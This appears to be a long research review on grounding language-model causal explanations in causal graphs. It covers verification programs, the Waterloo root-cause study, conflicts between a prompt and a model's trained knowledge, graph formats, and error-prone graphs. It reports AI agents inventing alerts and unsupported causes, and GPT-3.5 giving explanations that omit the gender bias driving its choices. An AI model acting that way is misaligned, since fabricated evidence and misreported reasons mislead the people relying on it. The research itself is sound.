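Some graphs, like the CPDAGs that Sun and colleagues used, do not specify the direction of every arrow. For these graphs, the program should apply the same rule as their model and accept a claim only if it holds in every graph that fits the evidence.

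*CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning, uses a similar loop to produce stories that convey a hidden causal graph. A model checks the stories. Missing variables, missing arrows and reversed arrows force a rewrite, but an extra direct effect only produces a warning. A check on explanations should be stricter about added causes than about omitted ones, because inventing a cause usually does more harm than leaving out a minor one. Still, twelve models recovered the hidden graphs from the stories almost without error. This supports using the method to describe a known graph, an easier task than explaining a table or an outage.

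*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves more of the checking to fixed rules. The system lists the arrows, directions and numbers from a reviewed graph as facts and generates its text from that list. The rules check the text for wrong names, numbers and directions, missing facts, and unsupported causal claims. Researchers then read the text. The two user studies measured how people understood and used the explanations, but did not measure how many invented causes the rules caught.

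A fixed rule is better than a model when the question has an exact answer. A program that searches a graph for a path, for example, raises no false alarms and always gives the same answer for the same graph. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared the two methods on argument graphs, which link claims to the reasons for them. The model found nearly all the structural defects, but it flagged almost one in ten correct graphs as defective and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input.

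### What the check misses

The lookup is exact, but the steps before it can introduce errors. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) extracted causal graphs from models' written reasoning with 82% recall and 91% precision. At these rates, a text with 100 causal links would yield about 90 extracted links, 82 of them right and 8 wrong. The 18 links that the extraction missed would never reach the lookup. If 20 of the 100 links were unsupported and the extraction missed them at the same rate, about four unsupported links would stay in the text unnoticed.

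Implied claims are especially hard to extract. Most readers of "The shop advertised, and orders soared" will infer that the advertising caused the rise in orders, though the sentence doesn't say so. A program that looks for words such as "caused" or "led to" will miss this claim, while a stricter program that treats every such sequence of events as a causal claim will also delete accurate descriptions of what happened.

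The program can also match a phrase to the wrong variable. If it matches "the December offers" to gift-buying, it will find an arrow to orders and approve a claim about discounts that the graph does not support. Or it may miss a match because the claim's wording differs from the variable's name, and remove a true claim.

A path also doesn't show the size of an effect, or whether the effect is positive or negative. Unless the arrows carry signs, a check for a path accepts "the holidays reduced orders" as well as "the holidays raised orders". Claims with numbers need a further test. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a program that determines whether one causal expression follows from another, given a graph. In the shop example, such a program could reject the step from P(high orders | advertising) = 0.62 to P(high orders | do(advertising))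 = 0.62, because the season affects both advertising and orders.

The lookup also cannot distinguish a possible cause from the actual one, so it would accept "orders were high last week because of the holidays" regardless of what happened that week. It would also accept any claim that matches an incorrect arrow in the graph.

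## Why do models assert causes that a correct graph does not contain?

A model can have an accurate graph and still name a cause that is not in it. It may not use the relevant part of the graph, or it may fill a gap with knowledge from its training. The graph's format can also make the arrows hard to follow. Even a model that follows the arrows may pick the wrong cause, because a graph usually allows many explanations of the same event.

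### The Waterloo study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo. They gave six open-weight models accurate graphs of two computer systems, one with 24 components and one with 60, and asked them to find the fault behind a set of alerts. The researchers built both graphs by hand from documentation and configuration files. The arrows show which services call or exchange data with each other and which machine hosts each service, so they mark routes along which problems can spread rather than established causal effects.

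The models worked in three ways. In the first, a model received all the alerts and the whole graph as text and answered in one pass. In the second, it worked as a ReAct agent and could query the graph only through tools, which could list a component's neighbours or every path between two components. In the third, called Plan-and-Execute, it used the same tools but wrote a plan first. Each time, the model had to rank three possible faults and name the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it had spread through the graph for each.

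The researchers tested 300 faults with different models, methods, formats and selections of alerts. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure, which the researchers had listed from earlier outputs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its assessments and found close agreement. The table shows how many runs contained some of these failures.

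| Failure | Whole graph in the prompt | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Causal claim that neither alerts nor graph support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Invented alert, log entry or measurement | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Cause that came after its supposed effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Early fixation on one explanation | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |

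The second row most closely addresses this section's question. GPT-5's instructions allowed plausible speculation that fitted the alerts and the graph, so the row does not simply count cautious guesses. The instructions give the example of a model that blames a slow shipping service on disk activity in a machine that it wrongly says hosts the service. In the graph, that machine does not host it.

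These percentages are the share of runs in which at least one of the three explanations contains the failure. A model that was confident about one fault still had to propose two more. The lower figures for Plan-and-Execute may partly reflect runs that broke down before producing an answer, which happened in 87.3% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 77.3% for the smallest Llama. GPT-5 stopped checking an explanation once it found invented evidence, so it may have missed some unsupported causal claims.

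Models also kept relying on claims after the evidence had contradicted them. For example, a model might assume that a service runs on one machine, receive tool output showing that it runs on another, and still base its diagnosis on the first machine. GPT-5 identified failures of this kind in 4.7% of ReAct runs and 12.7% of Plan-and-Execute runs.

Other material in the prompt can distract a model from the graph. Some of the alerts were traces, which report that a call from one service to another was slow or failed. When traces were present, models often focused on the calls and overlooked other relations in the graph, such as which machine hosts a service. Removing the traces usually increased the share of valid paths, by as much as 28 percentage points, and the share of correct diagnoses, by up to six or seven points. Removing the logs or the measurements, however, made the diagnoses worse.

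Every run included a graph in some form, so the study cannot show whether the graphs reduced unsupported claims. The models had 3 to 104 billion parameters and were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newer Gemini 3 Flash did far better as a ReAct agent in Jha and colleagues' tests on a different benchmark. The rates in the table are therefore poor estimates for current models, though current models may still fail in the same ways.

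### Valid paths and wrong causes

The researchers counted a path as valid if every step followed an arrow in the graph, and a diagnosis as correct if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. For the smaller system, the table compares the first-ranked answers of two models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (32 billion).

| | Llama 3.3: valid path | Llama 3.3: correct diagnosis | Qwen 3: valid path | Qwen 3: correct diagnosis |
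|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph in the prompt | 45% | 25% | 15% | 31% |
| ReAct | 62% | 27% | 11% | 29% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 72% | 23% | 11% | 24% |

Tools and planning made Llama's paths much more faithful to the graph, but its diagnoses did not improve. With Plan-and-Execute, 72% of its answers had a valid path and only 23% had a correct diagnosis, so at least 49% combined a valid path with a wrong diagnosis. On the larger system, Llama as a ReAct agent gave a valid path in 54% of cases and a correct diagnosis in 0.3%, hardly better than guessing.

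A valid path in the graph shows only that a fault could have spread that way. Suppose a slow website calls a database and shares a machine with a login service. The graph then contains one path to the website from the database and another from the login service through the shared machine. A model can describe either path without inventing an arrow, but if there was only one fault, at most one of the two explanations is right.

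Qwen made the opposite error, often finding the fault but describing a path that does not exist. As a ReAct agent, it was right in 29% of cases and gave a valid path in 11%, so more than half of its correct diagnoses came with an invalid path. A program that rejected every explanation with an invalid path would have discarded these correct diagnoses while keeping many of Llama's wrong ones. The program could still help check explanations, since an engineer who follows an invalid path may waste time or repair the wrong connection.

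A model can fail to use a correct graph. As a ReAct agent, the smallest Qwen model explored the graph with its tools in only 23.4% of runs, whereas the other models averaged about 94.5%. It gave a valid path in 1% of cases, but its diagnoses were correct in 27%, as often as Llama 3.3's. It could evidently infer many faults from the alerts alone, but then had to guess the path.

### When the prompt and parametric knowledge disagree

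A model that has read many times that advertising raises sales may be given a graph that shows no such effect. Its answer then depends on whether it follows the prompt or what it learned in training. Earlier research gave contradictory results on which one models follow. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted the new information about 96% of the time.

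Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that such studies created different situations. The quality of the text may also explain part of the gap. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, which could leave the rest inconsistent with the new name, whereas Xie and colleagues used passages written to support the new answer.

Jeripity Venkata compared the situations directly by giving five models 450 questions about simple facts, such as who directed a film, each with a sentence that stated a false answer. In the first situation, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In the second, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt specified whether to rely on the sentence or on the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false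 answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns appear to leave out responses that matched neither answer, so the 100% does not mean that every response followed the document.

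Models were less likely to replace their own answers with a supplied one when the question was about a well-known fact. Claude accepted the supplied answer 71.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.0% on the third of questions with the most popular subjects, compared with about 95% on the least popular third. Telling these two models what they had said before had much less effect than placing their answer in the conversation as their own turn.

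This suggests that the timing of a causal graph matters. If a model attributes the shop's orders to advertising before it receives the graph, it may defend that explanation, especially because the link between advertising and sales is so familiar. Supplying the graph before the first answer avoids this problem. But these conflicts were between two explicit answers, whereas a graph usually contradicts an invented cause only by omitting an arrow. A model may miss the conflict when the prompt contains no sentence about advertising and orders.

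### Combining supplied and remembered causes

Explanations often require knowledge that is not in the prompt. The shop's graph may contain season → gift-buying → orders, but the model has to supply the fact that December is in the holiday season without also adding its assumption about advertising.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-5 combine a supplied causal statement with what they already know. The models had to assume that one event causes another, then decide whether a second causal relation followed. Guessing would be right half the time.

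| Supplied statement | Example | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts the model's knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, also did poorly when the supplied statement contradicted its knowledge, but it almost always ignored statements unrelated to the question.

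Some of the apparent failures may come from the questions. "Assume that rain makes deserts expand" adds an arrow to the graph but doesn't rule out rain's usual effects, so a model that answers that heavy rain could kill a cactus is using real knowledge that still applies. One prompt even encouraged answers that went beyond the given context. The accuracy figures also combine missed causes with invented ones, so they don't measure how often the models added a relation that did not follow.

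After training on 160 examples, GPT-4o scored about 90% when the statement added new information, but improved only slightly when the statement contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training models to be factual makes them keep relying on stored knowledge. They did not test this on GPT-4o or GPT-5, but they did train small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, without factuality training.

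These small models erred in the other direction. Further training taught them to repeat the name in the supplied statement, even when it was irrelevant to the question. Mixing the same kind of exercise into the original training instead brought accuracy close to 100% on every type of question. They could therefore learn when to use the prompt and when to use stored facts, but learning this afterwards was much harder.

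### The form and size of the graph

The same graph can reach a model in many forms. Here are four versions of the shop's graph.

| Format | The shop's graph |
|---|---|
| Sentences | The season causes advertising and gift-buying. Gift-buying causes orders. Orders cause empty shelves. |
| Edge list | season → advertising, season → gift-buying, gift-buying → orders, orders → empty shelves |
| JSON, a common data format, listing each variable's causes | "advertising": ["season"], "gift-buying": ["season"], "orders": ["gift-buying"], "empty shelves": ["orders"] |
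| Adjacency matrix | One row of digits per variable, with 1 for an arrow and 0 for none. The row for season is 0 1 1 0 0. |

*CausalGraph2LLM* (Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz, 2024) compared seven formats for encoding a causal graph, using models that included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had to identify features of the graph, such as the causes of a variable, or the confounders or mediators between two variables. The format made a large difference. On questions about mediators, Mistral's F1 score was 0.21 with JSON and 0.46 with either of two formats designed for graphs. No single format was best for every model. GPT-4 did especially well with GraphML, one of those two formats, and Gemini with JSON.

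How well the format suited the question also mattered. The JSON version listed the causes of each variable, which made finding causes relatively easy. For a question like "Why did orders rise?", it may therefore help to list the causes under each outcome, so the model does not have to collect them from a long list of arrows.

The Waterloo researchers compared bulleted lists with JSON. Three of their larger models gave valid paths more often with lists, by more than 15 percentage points for Command R+, but lists did not consistently improve the diagnoses. In Xu and Fu's experiment, however, a bare list of edges did worse than a structured graph. These results do not support a general rule, so developers have to test the format with their own model and questions.

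Larger graphs give a model more arrows to search, but little evidence isolates the effect of size. With the whole graph in the prompt, 45% of Llama 3.3's first-ranked paths were valid on the smaller Waterloo system, but only 10% were valid on the larger one. When Llama used tools as a ReAct agent, the share fell only from 62% to 54%. This suggests that looking up a small part of a large graph can be easier than reading all of it. However, Command R+ lost only four percentage points with the whole graph in its prompt, and the two systems differ in more than size.

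### Arrows that are missing from the graph

Even when a graph is complete, a model may treat a missing arrow as an oversight. Stating explicitly that there is no effect removes this ambiguity. For example, "Advertising affects none of the other variables" rules out both direct and indirect effects on orders. Saying only that advertising has no direct effect would still allow an indirect one.

No study appears to have directly tested whether models invent fewer causes when the prompt states which ones are absent. The closest evidence on prompts comes from the adjacency matrix, which marks every absent arrow with a zero. In Sheth and colleagues' comparison, this format generally had the lowest average scores. But a matrix also forces the model to match rows and columns by position, which may be why it did badly, so the result is weak evidence on whether stating absent causes in plain sentences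 would help. Joshi and colleagues experimented with stated non-causes, but they changed the model's training, not its prompt.

Listing every missing arrow is impractical for all but the smallest graphs. The shop's five variables form 20 ordered pairs, and 16 of them have no arrow. ALARM, a standard medical graph that Sheth and colleagues used, has 37 variables and 46 arrows, which leaves 1,286 ordered pairs without one. It is more practical to state once in the prompt that the graph is complete, then name the few absent relations that a model is most likely to assume. If the graph is incomplete, the first statement would be false, and the model would have good reason to treat some missing arrows as unknown.

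A test could give the same model three prompts: the arrows alone, the arrows with a statement that the list is complete, and the arrows with both that statement and specific non-causes. It could then compare invented causes and coverage across the three.

### Telling the model to use only the graph

An instruction such as "use only these edges" seems an obvious remedy. Such instructions can be very effective for simple facts. In Jeripity Venkata's results, all five models followed the document in every scored answer when told to use nothing else.

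Older models followed such prompts less reliably. In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model could answer from memory, then gave it a text with a different answer and had it choose between the two. The score is the share of choices that matched the text, with more weight on harder questions. PopQA and MuSiQue are collections of factual questions.

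| Model and questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to follow the text | With proxy models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 92.2 |

The prompt raised the score by about 10 to 23 points but left it far below 100. Plausibility also affected how often models followed the text. On the MuSiQue questions, the prompted Llama model followed it 75.9% of the time when the new answer was of the same kind as the old one, but only 38.7% when it was of a different kind. Models may likewise follow a correct graph less often when it contains a surprising arrow. The larger models kept to their own answers more than smaller versions did.

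The last column shows an alternative to prompting. Wang and colleagues trained one small model to follow the supplied text and another to follow its own knowledge. As the large model chose each word, they adjusted its scores for the possible next words:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from the text-following model − score from the memory-following model)

A higher α gives more weight to the text. The method worked much better than the prompt, especially for Qwen, but it needs access to the large model's scores, which many commercial services do not provide. The method would also make the model follow an incorrect graph more closely.

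Neither study used causal graphs, and following one supplied answer is easier than writing a whole explanation without adding a cause. Sheth and colleagues did use causal graphs, and their example prompt included an instruction to answer only from the graph. The models still did better when the variables had meaningful names than when the same graphs had random labels. The names probably let the models use information from their training, which helps when it agrees with the graph and could hurt when it does not.

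The Waterloo researchers prompted ReAct agents to give reasoning that was "traceable through the knowledge graph". GPT-5 still found unsupported causal claims in most of the agents' runs. The researchers did not test the prompt without this request, so the request may have prevented some errors, but it did not limit these models to causes in the graph.

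## What happens when the graph is wrong or incomplete?

A model that follows a false causal graph will write a false explanation, and a program that checks the explanation against the same graph will approve it. This is a practical problem because errors occur in graphs from every source, whether texts, language models, datasets or experts.

### A 24-point effect that does not exist

Suppose the shop's manager draws a graph with only two variables, advertising → orders, and leaves out the season. A model receives this graph and the shop's totals, which show high orders in 62% of advertised weeks and 38% of other weeks. The graph contains no confounder, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the effect equals the simple difference:

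P(high orders | do(advertising)) − P(high orders | do(no advertising)) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

The model writes that advertising raises the chance of high orders by 24 percentage points. This claim matches an arrow in the graph, and the figure is correct for this graph, so the claim passes checks of both the arrows and the numbers, even though the true effect is zero. If the manager now advertises every week, the graph predicts that the share of weeks with high orders will rise from 50% to 62%, but it will stay at 50%.

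Leaving out the season causes more error here than including the false arrow. If the graph also had arrows from the season to advertising and to orders, a program would compare weeks within each season, find no difference and report an effect of zero, despite the false arrow. Data can correct a false arrow in this way if the graph and the table both include the confounder. A program that only checks for an arrow or path would still approve "advertising raised orders".

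If the manager knows that the season matters but has no record of it, the graph can include it as an unobserved variable. The effect of advertising then cannot be determined from the totals, and a correct answer says so. *CausalDS* tests this with stories that mention variables missing from the data, and some of its questions cannot be answered. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, which include these questions, GPT-6 Astra was correct 96.1% of the time, while ten other models scored between 66.5% and 81.4%. But the stories mention the hidden variable, whereas the manager's graph contains no sign of the season.

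Grounding a model in an unverified graph can appear to reduce hallucination when it only makes the model more consistent. Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, started with a graph of nine variables related to life expectancy, which an algorithm had derived from data. They had six models rate each of its 18 links in several wordings and counted contradictory ratings as hallucinations. The rate fell from 50% to 13.9% when the models also received the graph as text, with sentences such as "primary care physicians rate strongly affects life expectancy". Sng and colleagues treated the graph as a stand-in for the true one without testing its accuracy, and a false graph could have made the models' ratings just as consistent.

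### Graphs extracted from text

Many systems, including CausalRAG, build their graphs from documents. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, measured how well models do this. They collected 292 academic papers whose authors had drawn a causal diagram, then gave ten models the text without the diagram and asked them to reconstruct it. The average diagram had 25 variables and 37 arrows. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, produced these results:

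| How the researchers scored the arrows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, and credit for arrows that only the text supports | 85.3% | 30.5% |
| Credit only for arrows in the diagram | 35.0% | 28.3% |
| Credit only for arrows in the diagram, with the variable names supplied | 58.2% | 53.6% |

Most of the arrows that the models drew had some support in the text, but the models often chose different relations from those in the authors' diagrams. When they found the right relation, they rarely got its direction wrong. At a recall of 28%, a program that checked explanations against such a graph and treated it as complete would reject about seven in ten true claims of a direct effect.

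One of the papers uses sunshine, precipitation and arable land to represent a county's natural capital for agriculture. In its diagram, all three affect grain output. DeepSeek R1 left out sunshine and precipitation, linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops.

About 12% of the variables do not appear in the text at all, which explains some of the missing arrows. The diagrams also record assumptions made in the papers, so even a perfect reconstruction could be wrong about what causes what. Feedback loops appear in 90% of the diagrams, and the adjustment formula for acyclic graphs does not cover them.

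Newer models have similar trouble with informal text. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues, 2026) had models draw causal graphs from thousands of posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The models chose from a fixed list of variables, and the researchers compared the arrows with graphs based on official reports. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 64% and a recall of 45% for Irma, and 66% and 37% for Harvey. Grok 4.3, which could also search social media, had about the same precision but higher recall (57% and 44%). Artificial stories, such as those of Xu and Fu, are much easier for models.

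Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a match. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts with labelled causes and effects, a small Llama model had an F1 score of 7.6% when its wording had to match the labels exactly and 60.5% when a similar meaning was enough. Human readers do not always agree on causal links either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites a study in which a second person coding a text marked the same causal link between two factors as the first person 77% of the time.

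### Graphs proposed by a model

A shop without a graph might ask a language model to propose one, and the model will probably include the familiar arrow from advertising to orders. If the same model then writes that advertising affected orders, a program that checks the text against the graph will find the arrow and approve the claim. This check is circular, because the graph and the claim both come from what the model learned in training. It can catch a sentence that contradicts the graph, but not an error that appears in both. Using a second model to draw the graph helps only if the two models make different errors, which they may not, because they have learned from much of the same text.

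The causal graphs that language models propose can be very inaccurate. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, on average fewer than 2% of the arrows that models proposed for the 186-variable graph were in the reference graph. The larger models averaged 61% on the smallest graph, which has seven variables, but this was the only graph that any of the models seemed to recognise. In a separate check, five of the 12 models could list nearly all its variables when given only a reference to its source and a description of the subject.

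The models' confidence ratings did not reliably expose their errors. The ratings were at least 80% for 80.8% of the indirect links and 84.6% of the reversed links that the models wrongly accepted as direct causes. Agreement among several models or prompts looked like a better guide to accuracy, but its advantage was not statistically significant.

### Graphs learned from data

Data can help in choosing a graph, but several graphs can fit the same data equally well. The shop's totals fit advertising → orders. They also fit orders → advertising, because the shop advertised in 62% of the weeks with high orders and 38% of the others. They fit a third graph too, where an unrecorded factor, the season, affects both. More weeks of data would make the percentages more precise but would not favour any of these graphs. With more variables, patterns of independence can rule out some graphs, but the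 resulting CPDAG may still represent several.

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined data with language models' judgements to reconstruct 26 published graphs of 8 to 70 variables. They generated artificial data from the published graphs, and three statistical algorithms learned graphs from that data. Three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI proposed arrows from the variables' names and descriptions. For each pair of variables, a program averaged how strongly the algorithms and the language models supported an arrow in either direction, an undirected link and no link. It then built a graph from the best-supported links, skipping any arrow that would create a cycle.

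| | Data alone | Models alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True links found, in either direction | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| F1 score for the arrows | 0.662 | 0.572 | 0.760 |

The algorithms found more of the links, but the models gave the right direction for 96% of the true links they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Of the models' false arrows, 31% joined variables linked only through a mediator, and 30% joined variables that shared a common cause, which is the mistake of crediting advertising with the effect of the season.

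The models may have remembered some of these published graphs. To make this less likely, Kitson and Constantinou renamed the variables, so that "asia" in a well-known medical graph became "endemic_travel". Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how recognisable each graph still was, from 0 to 10. The medical graph ALARM scored 9, partly because its 37 variables made it easy to identify. Across all the graphs, recognisability had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with the improvement from combining the two sources (0.14 to 0.18).

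This audit did not test whether recognizing the graphs raised the models' own scores. In the published results, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.61 on six famous graphs that remained easy to identify and 0.56 on the other 20, so memory may have helped a little. The renaming could also reveal answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new names with the reference graph in its prompt, and one name described a blood disorder as "vaccine-induced".

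The artificial data contained no unrecorded common causes, so the study does not show whether combining the two sources would reveal a missing confounder like the season.

### Graphs drawn by experts

The reference graphs in that study came from experts or literature reviews, but experts also leave things out. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop about online consultations with doctors in England. Its 20 participants included patients, doctors, managers and researchers. One group drew a graph of how these consultations affect the use of hospital services, and the organisers drew their own from published studies. The two graphs contained 15 confounders in total, but only seven appeared in both.

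The workshop group missed six factors, including the patient's gender and the waiting time for other kinds of appointment. The organisers missed two, the patient's command of English and digital literacy, both of which clearly matter for a written online service. The final graph included all 15, but there may be others that neither group thought of.

Such differences can change a study's conclusions. *Let's DAG in*, an article on causal graphs in behavioural ecology, cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, partly because the teams had included different variables. Fox, Arah and colleagues report in *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias* that when scientific teams disagree about an analysis, the members often turn out to have assumed different causal structures.

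Researchers seldom publish the evidence behind their graphs. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) reviewed 72 causal graphs from four leading medical journals. Only 11 came with citations for their arrows, another 11 with a statement that evidence existed, and the other 50 had no stated basis.

The missing arrows in a causal graph need evidence too, because leaving one out means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. According to *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of health research, the average published graph has 12 variables and 29 arrows. An acyclic graph of 12 variables can have at most 66 arrows, so a typical author leaves out about 37, usually without comment.

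### Connected things and causes

An accurate graph can record something other than causation. A dependency map of a computer system, for example, shows which program calls which. In EoG's flash-sale example, extra traffic passed down the chain of calls, and the failure then spread back up it. But if an expired security certificate stops two programs at once, the call between them does not cause either failure. The map has the same arrow in both cases, and it may not show the certificate.

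*Causal Modeling* (2013) describes a similar problem in a statistical dependency graph, which has an edge between two processes even though an expert on the second would probably say that the first has no effect on it.

### General causes and actual causes

Even a correct causal graph only describes what can happen in general, like the graph in which either Billy's or Suzy's throw would break the window. So when Jeong and colleagues built a reference graph for each hurricane, they started from a general graph of how storms cause harm and kept only the arrows that the official report on that hurricane explicitly supported.

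They also gave the models only posts with no relevant information about the disaster and turned off search. The models should have drawn no arrows, but GPT-5.5 drew graphs for both hurricanes. All its arrows for Irma matched the reference graph, though they covered only 28% of the arrows in it. For Harvey, only 47% of its arrows matched. The posts supported none of these arrows, so the model must have relied on general knowledge of hurricanes or on what it remembered of these two. Some of the unmatched arrows may still be true, because an official report does not mention everything. Grok 4.3 also drew a graph for Irma but declined to draw one for Harvey.

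### Do models notice that the material is wrong?

A false graph would do less harm if models recognised its errors. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, studied this using text rather than graphs. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions about which people often hold false beliefs, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Each question came with a passage that stated the most common misconception. The model answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly.

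A five-step prompt raised this to 62.0%. The model had to give the answer that the passage implied, give its own answer, compare the two, find the statement behind any conflict and check it against established knowledge, and then decide. The test is a worst case, since a search would rarely return only a misconception. It also had no run without a passage, so it is unclear how many errors the passages caused.

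In a larger test, Chen and colleagues used 2,250 questions with accurate passages and with versions that a model had altered to include errors.

| | Accurate passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five-step prompt | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five-step prompt made the model less likely to be misled by false passages but less accurate with true ones. At these rates, it would produce more correct answers only if more than 54% of the passages were wrong. A simple instruction to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy on the altered passages to 73.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the five steps. Three Claude models scored 76% to 79% on the altered passages with the ordinary prompt, and the five steps added only two to five points. The altered passages may have been easier for Claude because Gemini had written them.

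None of these tests used causal graphs, but they suggest that this kind of check would miss the errors that matter most. The check compares the supplied material with what the model learned in training, so it can't catch a wrong arrow that is plausible, such as the one from advertising to orders. It could also lead a model to reject an arrow that is surprising but true.

### Can people find and correct the errors?

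Supporters of causal graphs reply that a graph does not need to be perfect to be useful. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary on public health research, concedes that nobody can draw a perfect graph but argues that a carefully drawn one makes its assumptions transparent. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* likewise describes it as a strength that a graph's simplifications are explicit and open to scrutiny. In the shop example, the sentence "advertising raised orders by 24 points" leaves unstated the assumption that nothing else affects both advertising and orders. The manager's graph makes that assumption visible by showing only those two variables, so a colleague might ask about Christmas.

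*Urinary tract infections in children* describes how a small team drafted a causal graph for a diagnostic tool and a wider group of specialists confirmed, corrected or expanded its arrows. Participants in a workshop run by Rodrigues and colleagues added two confounders to the organisers' graph. Neither project measured whether the corrected graph was more accurate. EvoCause measured this on artificial networks, where the edits greatly improved the diagnoses but hardly improved the accuracy of the arrows.

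Inspecting a graph is also hard. For *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*, researchers asked experts to judge graphs that programs had derived from medical records. The first experts found this difficult, partly because they had no reliable graph for comparison. The researchers then added a graph of lung cancer drawn by hand from the literature. This helped with the evaluation, but people who already have a reliable graph have less need for an automatically generated one.

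Omissions are especially hard to spot, because a reader can ask for evidence for an arrow in the graph but can't see that a variable, such as season, is missing. One way to reduce omissions is to start with arrows between all the variables and have people justify each one they remove. Rodrigues and colleagues planned to do this, but the discussion turned to finding confounders instead, and the organisers had to fill in some of the arrows afterwards. The method also only covers variables that somebody has already thought of.

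Researchers who show their causal graph do not always follow it. In 39 of the 72 cases that Deng and Du reviewed, the analysis did not match the graph. Some researchers left out confounders in their own graph, usually because they lacked the data, while others adjusted for variables without any justification in the graph.

When several graphs are plausible, Digitale et al. (2021) recommend checking whether they lead to different results. For the shop, the graph without the season gives an effect of 24 points. The graph with the season gives zero, or no answer if the shop did not record the season. An explanation that included both results would show the manager that the case for advertising depends on ignoring the holidays.

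## Can a causal graph make a model's account of its own decisions accurate?

Suppose a model recommends treatment B for a patient and adds, "I chose B because of the test result." This is a causal claim about the model, so a graph of the disease cannot verify it. The graph may show that the test result is a good reason to choose B, but the model may have chosen B because of the patient's age. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of models that decide legal questions, describes the same problem with citations. A model can name a real legal authority and describe it accurately even when its verdict does not depend on that authority.

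A researcher can test the claim by changing only the test result in the prompt and asking again. If the model chooses B as often as before, the test result probably did not matter. The exception is when the test result and another detail, such as the patient's age, would each have led to B alone, because changing only one of them then makes no difference. The researcher can also change details the model did not mention, to see whether its explanation left out something that mattered.

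*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, objects that existing tests of this kind do not suit language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a single changed answer proves little. Asking for an explanation may also affect the decision. Researchers can deal with the first problem by repeating each question many times and comparing how often the model gives each answer. They can reduce the second by asking for an explanation in every run, but the results then apply only to decisions the model makes while explaining itself.

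### Reasons given and reasons that mattered

Matton, Ness and colleagues based their method in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) on such repeated questions. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept the ages and skills the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender.

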